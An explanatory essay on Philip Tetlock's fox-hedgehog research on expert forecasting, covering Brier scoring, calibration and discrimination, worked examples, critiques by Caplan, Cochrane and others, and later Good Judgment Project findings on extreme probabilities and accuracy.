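# Hedgehog forecasters: extreme probabilities, poor calibration and confident forecasts about AI

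## How Tetlock sorted experts and scored their forecasts

In research on forecasting, a hedgehog is someone who explains most events through one big theory and applies it with confidence. A fox combines many partial ideas and readily doubts each of them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock introduced both terms to the field in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a book about some twenty years of predictions by people who studied politics and economics for a living. Tetlock reported that hedgehogs gave probabilities near 0% or 100% more often than foxes did and were less accurate overall. That result bears on any subject where some people forecast with great confidence, including the arrival and dangers of advanced AI. How far it applies depends on how Tetlock defined hedgehogs and accuracy.

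### The fox-hedgehog scale

The terms "fox" and "hedgehog" come from a line by the Greek poet Archilochus, in which the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. In a short 1953 book, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin used the line to sort writers, with Plato and Dante among the hedgehogs and Aristotle and Shakespeare among the foxes. Berlin meant this as a kind of game, which Tetlock later turned into a way of measuring experts.

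Tetlock sorted the experts with a questionnaire. *Quiz: Fox or Hedgehog?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, lists 13 statements from the book's appendix and converts Tetlock's statistical weights into points, so totals can range from −54 (hedgehog) to +54 (fox). In the most heavily weighted item, worth seven points, respondents read a description of Berlin's distinction and say where they would place themselves. The other items are less direct. Agreeing that politics is "more cloudlike than clocklike" adds four points. Agreeing with "I usually make important decisions quickly and confidently" subtracts four, and disliking "questions that can be answered in many different ways" subtracts six.

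*How to Win at Forecasting* (Tetlock, 2012) explains the distinction between clouds and clocks. Hedgehogs tend to see politics as clocklike, meaning that an observer with the right theory and facts could predict it almost perfectly. If politics is instead cloudlike, even the best-prepared observer will do little better than chance.

Most people score between the ends of such a scale. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a follow-up post on the same blog, reports its author's own score as −7, a weak hedgehog. The Good Judgment Project, the forecasting team that Tetlock later ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, used a revised scale from 1 (fox) to 7 (hedgehog). The project's *Survey Results*, a feedback page for one participant, gives an average of 3.81 across all forecasters and a standard deviation of 0.52, which puts most of them close to the middle.

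The revision also changed what the scale measured. It moved two of the 2005 statements, about finding indecisive people annoying and about preferring company that disagrees with you, to a separate scale for "need for closure", the wish for a definite answer. The 2005 hedgehog score therefore combined a taste for grand theory with some impatience with ambiguity, and later studies that use the revised scale do not test quite the same combination.

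### The design of the study

Tetlock began collecting forecasts in 1984, while American experts were arguing about how to deal with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev then came to power and took the country in a direction that neither liberals nor conservatives had predicted. Tetlock recalled that nearly everyone had a compelling explanation afterwards. Experts can do this easily as long as they forecast in words, because a word like "could" may mean a one-in-ten-million chance when the subject is an asteroid strike in the next 25 seconds, and a 60% or 70% chance in another conversation.

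Tetlock had 284 experts put numbers on their forecasts. They had, on average, more than 12 years of experience in their specialties, and most held a doctorate. A typical question offered three outcomes: no change, more of something, or less of it. Collins gives two examples in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's book. Will a government keep its present strength at the next election, lose some or gain some? Will GDP growth be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%? Experts rated each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10. Ratings of 6, 3 and 1 meant probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%.

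On this coarse scale, an expert who used only whole points and believed an event had a 97% chance had to record 90% or 100%, so some forecasts recorded as certain may have been rounded from near-certainty.

The questions concerned outcomes one, three or five years ahead, and experts answered questions both inside and outside their own fields. Most of the questions had resolved by 2003, according to *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023). A few small side exercises covered 25 and even 100 years, but the 2005 book contained no evidence on accuracy beyond five years.

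Published figures for the number of forecasts differ by a factor of three. Epstein (2019), in *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts*, gives 82,361 "probability estimates", and a review of *Superforecasting*, a later book that Tetlock co-wrote, calls the same 82,361 "predictions". *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), a paper Tetlock co-wrote, puts the total at about 29,000. The figures are consistent if the larger one counts every probability separately. At three probabilities per question, 82,361 estimates come to about 27,450 forecasts, and the count would be closer to 29,000 if some questions had only two outcomes. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but other explanations seem unlikely. The best single estimate is about 28,000 forecasts.

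Tetlock compared the experts with Berkeley undergraduates, simple rules that extended the recent past into the future, and statistical models. The most famous comparison was with the "chimp", an imaginary forecaster who knows nothing and gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third. The answer options helped the chimp somewhat. Collins relays the economist Bryan Caplan's complaint that the questions were hard and the options narrow, so experts could not earn credit for ruling out absurd outcomes, such as GDP growing by a million per cent.

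### Three meanings of "extreme"

Accounts of Tetlock's book often describe hedgehogs as "extreme", which can mean that they give probabilities near 0% or 100%, make surprising predictions, or hold radical political opinions. Readers who confuse these meanings will misread the findings.

In this literature, extremity means how close a stated probability is to 0% or 100%. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, treat it as a sign of confidence that researchers can measure from the forecasts themselves, without asking people how sure they feel. An extreme forecast isn't necessarily a mistake, or even very daring. Anyone who knows that coups are rare in stable democracies will put the chance of one in such a country next year close to zero.

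A bold call is a forecast of an unusual outcome, or a forecast far from what most forecasters expect, whatever probability the forecaster assigns. Suppose that in 1988 one expert is 99% sure that the Soviet Union will still exist in a year. That probability is extreme, but nobody would find the forecast surprising. A second expert gives the Soviet Union a 25% chance of collapsing within three years, when colleagues say 2%. This is a bold call made at a moderate probability, even though the expert thinks the collapse probably won't happen.

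Tetlock measured experts' political beliefs, including how extreme they were, separately from their style of thinking. He placed experts between left and right, between realists and idealists about world politics, and between optimists and pessimists about human prospects. He found hedgehogs across these ranges. The Long Now Foundation (2007), summarising a talk by Tetlock, quotes a slogan for the book, "How you think matters more than what you think," and gives a Marxist and a libertarian theory as equally good examples of a hedgehog's one big idea.

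All three meanings appear within a few pages of each other in LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*. LeCompte writes that hedgehogs "swing for the fences" by assigning probabilities of 0% or 100%, that they make bolder predictions than foxes, and that hedgehogs with extreme views do especially badly. These are separate findings, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

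### Calibration and discrimination

A single outcome tells us very little about whether a probability was right. If an expert says 90% and the event doesn't happen, the expert may have been wrong, or this may have been the one time in ten when it doesn't. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) pointed out in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* that a single case can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Forecasters who give any other probability have to be judged on many forecasts taken together.

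Calibration is how closely an expert's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an expert is well calibrated, about 80% of the events they gave an 80% chance will happen. An expert is overconfident if fewer events happen than predicted, both at 80% and at other high probabilities.

Discrimination, which some papers call resolution, is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without it. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, somebody who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Tetlock and Mellers worried about intelligence analysts who keep a respectable record in this way, by "never straying far from minor shades of maybe". Good forecasters therefore sometimes need to give extreme probabilities, but these become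 a problem when forecasters don't know enough to justify them.

### The Brier score

The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. For a yes/no question, the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and each forecast scores the squared difference between the outcome and the stated probability. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. The Brier score is the average over all forecasts, and lower is better.

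Because the errors are squared, a confident mistake worsens the score far more than a confident success improves it. Suppose a forecaster says 95% instead of 70%. If the event happens, the score improves from 0.09 to 0.0025, a gain of 0.0875. If it does not, the score worsens from 0.49 to 0.9025, a loss of 0.4125. Saying 95% improves the average score only if such events happen more than 82.5% of the time.

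Scores from different papers aren't always directly comparable, because the papers use different scales. Good Judgment Project papers add up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every score on a yes/no question. Scores in the version that Atanasov and Himmelstein define run from 0 to 2, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.5. The rest of this section uses the 0 to 1 scale, on which the same forecast scores 0.25.

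The score also splits exactly into three parts:

**Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + variance of outcomes**

Calculating calibration and discrimination starts with grouping the forecasts by stated probability. The calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's probability and the share of its events that happened, weighted by group size. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share and the share of all events that happened, weighted the same way. The variance of outcomes is that overall share multiplied by one minus itself. It depends only on the questions, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same set.

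A forecaster therefore beats someone who always repeats the overall rate only when discrimination is larger than calibration error. On three-way questions, the chimp assigns a probability of one third to every outcome. Exactly one of the three outcomes happens each time, so the chimp is perfectly calibrated. An expert who knows a fair amount can still lose to it by overstating what he or she knows.

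### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 100 yes/no questions, the evidence points toward the event in 50, and it happens in 70% of those. In the other 50, the evidence points against the event, and it happens in 30%. A fox and a hedgehog both correctly identify which questions belong to which group. The fox gives probabilities of 70% for the first group and 30% for the second, while the hedgehog gives 95% and 5%. A third person always says 50%.

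| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Calibration error | Discrimination | Variance of outcomes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 70% and 30% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Hedgehog | 95% and 5% | 0.0625 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.2725 |
| Always 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The hedgehog scores worse than the person who knows nothing, despite telling the two piles apart as well as the fox. The gap of 0.0625 between fox and hedgehog is all calibration error, the square of the 25 percentage points by which the hedgehog exaggerates. If the hedgehog had said 90% and 10% instead, the exaggeration would be 20 points and the calibration error 0.04. That would cancel the value of the sorting and give a score of 0.25, the same as knowing nothing. If the forecasts are more extreme than that, a listener who takes them at face value does worse than someone who knows nothing, even though the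 hedgehog has real knowledge.

The fox and the hedgehog discriminate equally well by the measure in the formula, which depends only on how the questions are sorted into piles, not on the piles' labels. A simpler measure subtracts the average probability given to events that did not happen from the average given to events that did. It gives the fox 0.16 and the hedgehog 0.36, so the hedgehog appears to discriminate better, but only because it used more extreme probabilities. A claim that confident forecasters discriminate better therefore needs to be checked for which measure it uses.

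An audience that only counts correct forecasts would have trouble noticing a hedgehog's overconfidence. Suppose a hedgehog makes 100 forecasts at 95% confidence and 70 of them come true. A fox who leans the same way on every question, but less confidently, is also right 70 times and seems less impressive on television. The hedgehog's overconfidence shows only in the 30 misses, because forecasts made at 95% should miss about five times in 100.

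## What the 2005 study found about hedgehogs

On average, the experts in Tetlock's study barely beat the chimp, but hedgehogs and foxes had different records. Gardner and Tetlock (2011) wrote in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, the lead essay in a Cato Unbound debate, that hedgehogs would have lost to the chimp "rather soundly". Foxes would have beaten it, and sometimes also a rule that always predicted more of the same, though not by much. Not every fox forecast better than every hedgehog.

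### How foxes and hedgehogs ranked

*Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reproduces scores from the book. The post doesn't explain the accuracy measure, so the order of the rows is more informative than the differences between their scores.

| Forecaster or method | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Statistical models | 0.07 |
| Cautious extrapolation of each case's past | 0.035 |
| Aggressive extrapolation of each case's past | 0.025 |
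| Foxes | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0.00 |
| Base rates that include the forecast period | 0.00 |
| Chimp | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Recent base rates, "restrictive" version | −0.025 |
| Recent base rates, "expansive" version | −0.045 |

The statistical models, which predict a variable from its own past values and those of related variables, easily beat every group of people. But mechanical rules that repeated recent base rates did no better than the hedgehogs. One version matched the average expert, but it had an unfair advantage because its base rates included the years it was meant to predict.

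The statistical models explained 47% of the variation in outcomes on average. The best foxes explained about 20%, and the worst hedgehogs less than 7%. Because these last two figures compare the best of one group with the worst of the other, they overstate the difference between a typical fox and a typical hedgehog. Collins reports that foxes did better on discrimination as well as calibration. Tetlock's hedgehogs therefore exaggerated and, unlike the hypothetical hedgehog in the worked example, were also worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

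Across the whole group, foxes tended to be better calibrated than hedgehogs. Atanasov and Himmelstein list the correlation between experts' positions on the fox-hedgehog scale and their calibration as 0.35, which means the scale accounts for about 12% of the variation in calibration (0.35 squared). That is a respectable result for a short questionnaire, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Experts who were well calibrated on short-range questions also tended to be well calibrated on long-range ones (a correlation of 0.53), which would be unlikely if the scores were mostly luck.

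Education, years of experience and access to classified information made no significant difference to forecasters' accuracy. In the book's opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, which Barnes & Noble publishes as an excerpt, Tetlock adds that accuracy did not differ between left and right, or between academic schools, in the ways partisans had expected.

The experts as a whole were often overconfident. In Knowledge at Wharton's interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that when experts were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time. In the worked example, an exaggeration of that size exactly cancelled the value of what the forecaster knew, so it is not surprising that the average expert finished so close to the chimp.

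### Where hedgehogs did worst

Foxes outperformed hedgehogs at both short and long range, but LeCompte singles out hedgehogs' long-range forecasts in their own speciality as especially weak. Hedgehogs did worse on their own subjects than on other people's, while foxes did better on their own subjects than outsiders did.

Political views mattered in a similar way. Among hedgehogs, people with extreme views forecast far worse than moderates. Among foxes, extreme views made little difference, and LeCompte reports that they even helped slightly. The blogger Bayesian Investor complained in *Book review* (2006) of finding no definition of an "extremist" in the book, and wondered whether it meant someone who predicted a lot of change or someone far from the average forecast. LeCompte and *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* both take it to mean someone near either end of a scale of political belief, such as left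 to right. Dividing 284 experts by thinking style, speciality and politics leaves fairly small groups, so these results are less secure than the overall ranking.

In Effective Altruism's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock said it was a misconception to conclude from the result about specialities, as some readers have, that knowledge is useless or even harmful. In the book, as quoted by Bayesian Investor, he wrote that beyond a minimum, expertise "translates less into forecasting accuracy than it does into overconfidence". Knowledge does sometimes help. Tetlock and colleagues later analysed long-range forecasts from 1988 and 1997 and found that specialists had beaten generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons.

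### How one theory can lead to overconfidence

Tetlock's explanation is that somebody who explains events through one theory will keep finding reasons that point the same way. The experts' own explanations fit this account. Hedgehogs were more likely to say "moreover", while foxes used more words like "however". Experts who balanced opposing considerations in this way tended to be less overconfident, with a correlation of −0.37.

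Extra knowledge can then make forecasts worse, because a specialist has more facts from which to pick the ones that suit the theory. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock said that such experts use their knowledge selectively "to justify increasingly extreme predictions". He measured part of this process and found that experts of both kinds set a higher standard for evidence against their views than for evidence in favour, and that hedgehogs did so more than foxes. Hedgehogs defended the practice by saying that challenges to established knowledge deserve extra scrutiny. That is reasonable up to a point, since a surprising report is more likely than an ordinary one to be mistaken. But hedgehogs also responded less than foxes did to the quality of the new evidence. Selective reading may explain why hedgehogs did badly on their own subjects, but this is still an inference.

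Hedgehogs also predicted too much change. Most experts did, and specialists did so more than outsiders. LeCompte attributes the hedgehogs' poor results to this habit. Over a few years most things stay roughly as they are, so a forecaster who keeps expecting upheaval will often be wrong. Having a theory about why a government must fall may make its fall easier to imagine, although this too is interpretation. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. The book came out only about twenty years after he began collecting forecasts, so it could not show whether hedgehogs also overpredict change over several decades.

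A forecaster who learned from such mistakes would become less confident over time. Bayes' theorem gives how much a result should change someone's confidence in a theory, based on their prior confidence and on how likely the result was if the theory was right compared with if it was wrong. After successful forecasts, hedgehogs moved 80% of the distance the theorem required and foxes 60%. After failed forecasts, foxes still moved about 59% of the distance, but hedgehogs moved only about 19%. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

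A hypothetical case shows how this builds up. Suppose a fox and a hedgehog are each 80% confident in a theory that gives an event an 80% chance, while a rival theory gives it 20%. If the event doesn't happen, their confidence should fall to 50% under Bayes' theorem. At Tetlock's average rates, the fox's falls to about 62% and the hedgehog's only to 74%. Suppose a second forecast of the same kind then succeeds. The two results cancel out, so a perfect Bayesian would be back at 80%. The fox ends at 77%, but the hedgehog ends at about 88%, more confident than before the two forecasts.

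Experts had many ways to avoid admitting a mistake, and LeCompte lists seven from the book. An expert could say the event had almost happened, that it would still happen later, or that an unforeseeable shock had intervened. Some called the forecast "the right mistake" because it erred on the side of safety. Tetlock heard the same arguments from supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq when nobody found weapons of mass destruction. Some said the weapons would still turn up, and others said it had been prudent to overestimate Saddam Hussein. Hedgehogs relied on such defences more than foxes did. Collins adds that experts often claimed near misses for themselves, but almost none allowed their rivals the same excuse.

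Tetlock measured one-sided explanations, excessive predictions of change and slow updating. He did not assign people to think like foxes or hedgehogs, so the idea that each habit leads to the next is an interpretation. The closest he came to testing it was a set of exercises meant to make experts more open-minded, but these did not work as hoped.

### When foxes considered too many possibilities

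In these exercises, experts worked through detailed scenarios before giving their probabilities. One exercise, at around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec, was about whether Canada would break up. When experts answered the simple question, their probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. When they then considered many paths with different combinations of election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of hostility, their probabilities added up to 158% on average, and those of the foxes to 209%.

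Foxes gave too much probability to each scenario because each was plausible enough to deserve some. Hedgehogs had less trouble because they dismissed scenarios that didn't fit their theory. The experts then had to lower their probabilities until they added up to 100%. The foxes' revised answers differed from their first ones and were less accurate, about as poor as those of the hedgehogs, whose accuracy didn't change.

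Asking experts to consider more possibilities made foxes less accurate and did not help hedgehogs. LeCompte describes the evidence that these exercises reduce accuracy as limited, but it still counts against the idea that foxes do better simply because they consider more possibilities. Foxes may do well in ordinary forecasting because they weigh several ideas against one another, and they may lose this advantage when given a long list of vivid stories.

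### Whether rare hits make up for the misses

Hedgehogs sometimes foresee events that almost everyone else misses. *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, the Long Now Foundation's summary of Tetlock's 2007 talk, says they predicted the civil war in Yugoslavia, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the collapse of the internet bubble. It also lists failed predictions, including a global depression, a nuclear attack by a developing country and a rise in the Dow Jones share index to 36,000. The summary gives no probabilities and doesn't count the misses, so these examples don't show how many false alarms there were for each success. According to LeCompte, hedgehogs were wrong more often than right when they were boldest.

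In *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011), their reply to critics, Gardner and Tetlock agreed that hedgehogs made a disproportionate share of the spectacular hits, and said that whether these are worth the false alarms is a value judgement. This is true of bold calls, but it does not excuse extreme probabilities. If spending $5 million would prevent a loss of $100 million, a 10% chance of the loss is enough to justify the spending, so the forecaster does not need to say 90%.

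Tetlock also tested whether changing the scoring would close the gap between hedgehogs and foxes. Extra credit for difficult questions didn't, because it raised both groups' scores. Allowing for disputes about what had happened didn't either, because foxes and hedgehogs raised such disputes about equally often. Hedgehogs gained more from the other two changes, a bonus for being right with an extreme probability and partial credit for near misses. But no reasonable bonus was large enough to close the gap, and partial credit closed it only when it was implausibly generous.

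In the worked example, the hedgehog was right on 70 questions out of 100 and had a Brier score of 0.2725, against 0.21 for the fox. To make their scores equal with a bonus, a scorer would have to subtract about 0.09 for each of the hedgehog's correct forecasts. Each of those forecasts scored only 0.0025 before the bonus, so being right at 95% would then earn a better score than perfect foresight does under the normal rules. To do the same with credit for near misses, the scorer would have to remove about half of the penalty for every wrong forecast, including the fox's. These are not Tetlock's own figures, but they show why a small adjustment cannot make up for this much overconfidence.

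Some hedgehogs also defended their forecasts by saying that the questions covered too short a period, and that their theories would prove right in the long run. Collins replies that the hedgehogs held conflicting theories, so only a few of them could be right about the long run. Others said that they had been trying to influence events or attract attention, rather than to be accurate. LeCompte reports that this motive was unrelated to either accuracy or thinking style.

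The average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95% of the individual hedgehogs, and about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts, because the hedgehogs made large errors in opposite directions that partly cancelled out. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in their *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, suggest consulting four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog. Tschoegl had worked in Tokyo as an economist for a Swiss bank, whose clients wanted to know the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one. The advice depends on finding hedgehogs who disagree, because the errors of people who share one theory will not cancel.

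### Fame and overconfidence

Most people hear hedgehogs one at a time, often on television. Tetlock found a correlation of 0.33 between experts' overconfidence and their fame, which he measured by how often they appeared in the media or worked as advisers and consultants. Menand's *Everybody's an Expert* quotes a passage from the book that describes experts in demand as "more overconfident than their colleagues who eked out existences far from the limelight".

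Tetlock thinks that the media prefer confident experts. He asked Knowledge at Wharton to imagine a television producer choosing between two guests. One is sure that there will soon be a fundamentalist coup in Saudi Arabia. The other explains that some forces threaten the government and others protect it, so probably not much will change. In Tetlock's example, the producer chooses the first guest. His explanation is plausible, but the correlation between fame and overconfidence would look the same if fame made experts more confident, or if experts exaggerated to become famous. The correlation is also modest, so plenty of well-known experts must have been no more overconfident than their colleagues.

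### Whether the test was fair to experts

Bryan Caplan thought the questions were too hard, and objected in particular that Tetlock had left out the ones on which experts do best. In *Tackling Tetlock* (Bet On It), he pointed out that Tetlock deliberately avoided "dumb questions" that would have annoyed the experts, and that experts often have good reason to agree on such questions. In his view, the study showed that experts were overconfident about controversial subjects, but not about the core findings of their fields. He added in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* (Bet On It) that the Berkeley undergraduates had done far worse than both the experts and the chimp.

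Foxes and hedgehogs faced the same kinds of question, so this objection does not explain why foxes did better, though the choice of questions could have affected the size of the difference. Probabilities near 0% and 100% are usually right on easy questions, so using them would have hurt hedgehogs' scores less if the test had included more easy questions.

Bueno de Mesquita (2010), a political scientist, argued in *Judging Judgment* that Tetlock had chosen experts for their knowledge of facts rather than their methods, so the study showed little about what a good theory can do when someone applies it systematically. Bueno de Mesquita collects information from many experts and feeds it into a single model based on game theory, an approach he credits with about 90% accuracy. Gardner and Tetlock called this combination of fox and hedgehog plausible, but asked whether the model could beat a simple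 average of the same experts' forecasts, which is often hard to do. In the 2005 study, people who applied one big idea by judgement alone did badly, but the most accurate forecasts came from formal models, so the results do not count against models like his.

*In Defense of the Hedgehogs*, the economist John Cochrane's response in the Cato Unbound debate, distinguishes between predicting what will happen and predicting what a policy would change. Cochrane argued that nobody is good at predicting whether unemployment will fall next quarter, but that economists know a good deal about the effects of tariffs or a minimum wage. For questions about the effects of policy, Cochrane argued, it helps to keep to a few principles and ignore distracting detail. Cochrane's example was Milton Friedman, who correctly argued in 1968 that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down and would end in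 stagflation (high inflation and high unemployment together), while economists with large computer models got this wrong.

Gardner and Tetlock replied that such claims are very hard to test. If a government adopts something close to the policy and the predicted effect doesn't follow, the forecaster can say it was not quite the right policy. They also doubted such claims because experts are no better at predicting changes of policy than at predicting anything else, and become less accurate as they judge more complicated combinations of events. Neither reason quite answers Cochrane, whose claim was about what follows once a policy is in place, not about whether a government will adopt it.

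Cochrane's own evidence was also thin, since one famous success doesn't show how often hedgehogs are wrong about policy. The economist Robin Hanson, another participant, pointed out that researchers could score conditional forecasts by collecting a large number and counting only those whose conditions came true, and he asked whether Cochrane would take part in such a study. Tetlock's results apply to forecasts of what will happen, and Cochrane's claim about the effects of policies remains untested until someone carries out a study like the one Hanson described.

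## Later tests of whether bold forecasters are less accurate

Since 2005, researchers have tested bold calls and extreme probabilities separately. Among economists, those with the most successful bold calls tended to be less accurate overall. But in the Good Judgment Project, people who gave more extreme probabilities were slightly more accurate, and self-described hedgehogs did only slightly worse than others.

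### Why a correct bold call can be a bad sign

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, business-school professors, argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting a rare success can be a sign of poor judgement. A forecaster who takes into account how rare big successes are will seldom predict one, even when the early signs are good. A forecaster who overreacts to good signs will predict many more, and so will correctly predict more of those that happen.

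In a hypothetical example, a company launches 1,000 products, and 50 become hits. Early sales look promising for 210 products, of which 20 become hits, so promising sales raise the chance of a hit from 5% to only about 10%. Six of the 210 have outstanding early sales, and five of those six become hits. A careful forecaster predicts hits only for the six, while one who overreacts predicts hits for all 210.

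| Forecaster | Hits predicted | Correct calls | False alarms | Missed hits | Products judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 | 5 | 1 | 45 | 95.4% |
| Overreacting | 210 | 20 | 190 | 30 | 78.0% |

The second forecaster, who overreacts, makes four times as many correct calls but almost five times as many mistakes. Even if only one forecaster in five overreacts, that minority makes half of all the correct calls. Anyone who hears only about the successes will therefore hear about many forecasters who overreact. In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang warns that awards for the best forecaster could go to "a procession of cranks".

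Other research supports the assumption about weak evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, used a controlled experiment and data from betting and financial markets, and found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, found that professional forecasters revise their economic predictions too much, and that a model in which they are overconfident about their own information fits the data. These findings are about people in general, but Denrell and Fang's argument also depends on some people overreacting more than others.

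The hypothetical company also employs nobody with exceptional insight. A forecaster who could pick out 20 hits with only two false alarms would also be among the people who got one right, so the argument depends on how rare such forecasters are. The 2010 paper allows for this and concludes only that a successful prediction "may" indicate poor ability. In the interview *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) went further and said that successful bold predictions don't signal competence at all. That is too strong as a general rule, as Denrell's own comparison with sprinting suggests. Nobody wins an Olympic 100 metres by luck, so the rule can apply only where luck has a large effect on results.

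### What economists' forecasts showed

Denrell and Fang tested the argument in two laboratory experiments, where, according to Denrell, people whose wild predictions came true were on average the worst predictors. They also used quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation that economists had given to the *Wall Street Journal*. The analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of unusual outcomes (six) had the worst record, missing the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

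Denrell's example of a lucky call is Sung Won Sohn's prediction of high inflation when most economists expected it to be low. Sohn credited a visit to a Californian jeans producer that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

According to a hostile review on the blog Daily Speculations, Denrell and Fang treated a forecast as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average prediction. The review reports that economists who made more of these forecasts when the outcome was also extreme had larger errors overall, with a correlation of 0.53. The reviewer objected that the data covered only three years, from mid-2002 to mid-2005, and that people who often stray from the average are bound to have larger errors.

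The objection about the data is fair, because three years contain few real surprises. The other objection is weaker. Economists who strayed from the average would have made smaller errors if they had known something their colleagues didn't, and the data suggest that most had no such knowledge.

Part of what looks like overconfidence may be an attempt to beat other forecasters. Denrell chose the *Journal* forecasts because the economists had no incentive to be optimistic, but they may still have wanted to stand out. LeCompte's *Why Gurus Go to Extremes* summarises a 2007 model by Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler in which competition makes it rational to exaggerate. Suppose everyone believes an event has a 70% chance, and all but one forecaster say so. The one who says 100% has a 70% chance of getting the best score on that question, even though exaggerating worsens their expected Brier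 score from 0.21 to 0.30.

### Hedgehogs in the Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project began in 2011 as one of five university teams in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts from the project's first two years, made by 743 volunteers about 199 events. The volunteers all had at least a bachelor's degree. Before forecasting, they spent about two hours on tests of intelligence, political knowledge and thinking style, and rated themselves as foxes or hedgehogs. Mellers and colleagues expected the more open-minded forecasters, including foxes, to do better.

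The fox-hedgehog ratings barely predicted accuracy. Hedgehogs had slightly worse Brier scores after adjustment for question difficulty, but the correlation was only 0.09, which was not statistically significant and accounts for less than 1% of the variation between forecasters. A questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking, meaning a willingness to look for evidence against one's own views, predicted better accuracy, with a correlation of 0.10. These correlations are nearly the same size, so they are weak evidence that open-mindedness matters and being a fox does not.

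Atanasov and Himmelstein repeated the test with two more years of data and a ten-item scale, which 311 of their forecasters had completed. The correlation was 0.08, again not significant. The scale's reliability, a measure of how well the answers to its items agree, was 0.31, well below the minimum of 0.7 that researchers usually want. A standard correction for this raises the correlation to about 0.14, which is still small. But with only 311 people, the corrected figure could be as high as 0.34, just below the 0.35 that Tetlock found for calibration.

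The self-described hedgehogs did not give more extreme probabilities either. The correlation between the scale and extremity was −0.01, so their results can't show whether extreme probabilities make forecasters less accurate.

Atanasov and Himmelstein point out that the project chose its superforecasters, the top 2% in each season, by accuracy alone. It didn't use fox-hedgehog scores to combine people's forecasts either. Some popular accounts suggest instead that the project succeeded by recruiting foxes. Epstein, for example, wrote that its approach was to "identify a small group of the foxiest forecasters".

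What people did while forecasting predicted their accuracy better than how they described themselves. Forecasters who updated more often were more accurate (a correlation of 0.32), as were those who updated in smaller steps (0.45), even when Atanasov and Himmelstein measured updating and accuracy on different questions. They also cite Karvetski and colleagues (2021), who studied forecasters' written explanations in IARPA's and later tournaments. Forecasters who weighed opposing considerations against each other were more accurate, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.28 in two sets of data. Tetlock had associated a similar habit, saying "however", with foxes. The evidence linking accuracy to fox-like reasoning is therefore stronger than the evidence linking it to answers on the questionnaire.

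### How overconfident the volunteers were

Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, compared confidence with accuracy in 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 of the project's forecasters over three years. On average, confidence exceeded accuracy by only about 3%. Both rose at about the same rate as new information came in, so forecasters did not become more overconfident.

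The project also randomly assigned people to different kinds of training, and to work alone or in online teams. The probability training took about an hour and taught people to check how often similar events had happened before, average several opinions, use statistical models where they could, and watch for common biases, including too much caution and too much confidence. The training halved overconfidence over the following year, and training and teamwork together reduced it to 1%.

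Errors of this size add little to a Brier score. If every forecast were 3 percentage points too extreme, the calibration error would add 0.0009. The 20-point error that Tetlock's experts made when they were 90% confident adds 0.04, more than forty times as much.

The volunteers were most overconfident in their most confident forecasts, but more cautious forecasts would not necessarily have been more accurate. Suppose a forecaster gives a 97% chance to events that happen 92% of the time. The forecaster's average Brier score is about 0.076. A colleague who gives the same events an 80% chance gets a worse score, 0.088, because 80% is further from 92% than 97% is.

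### Extreme probabilities and accuracy

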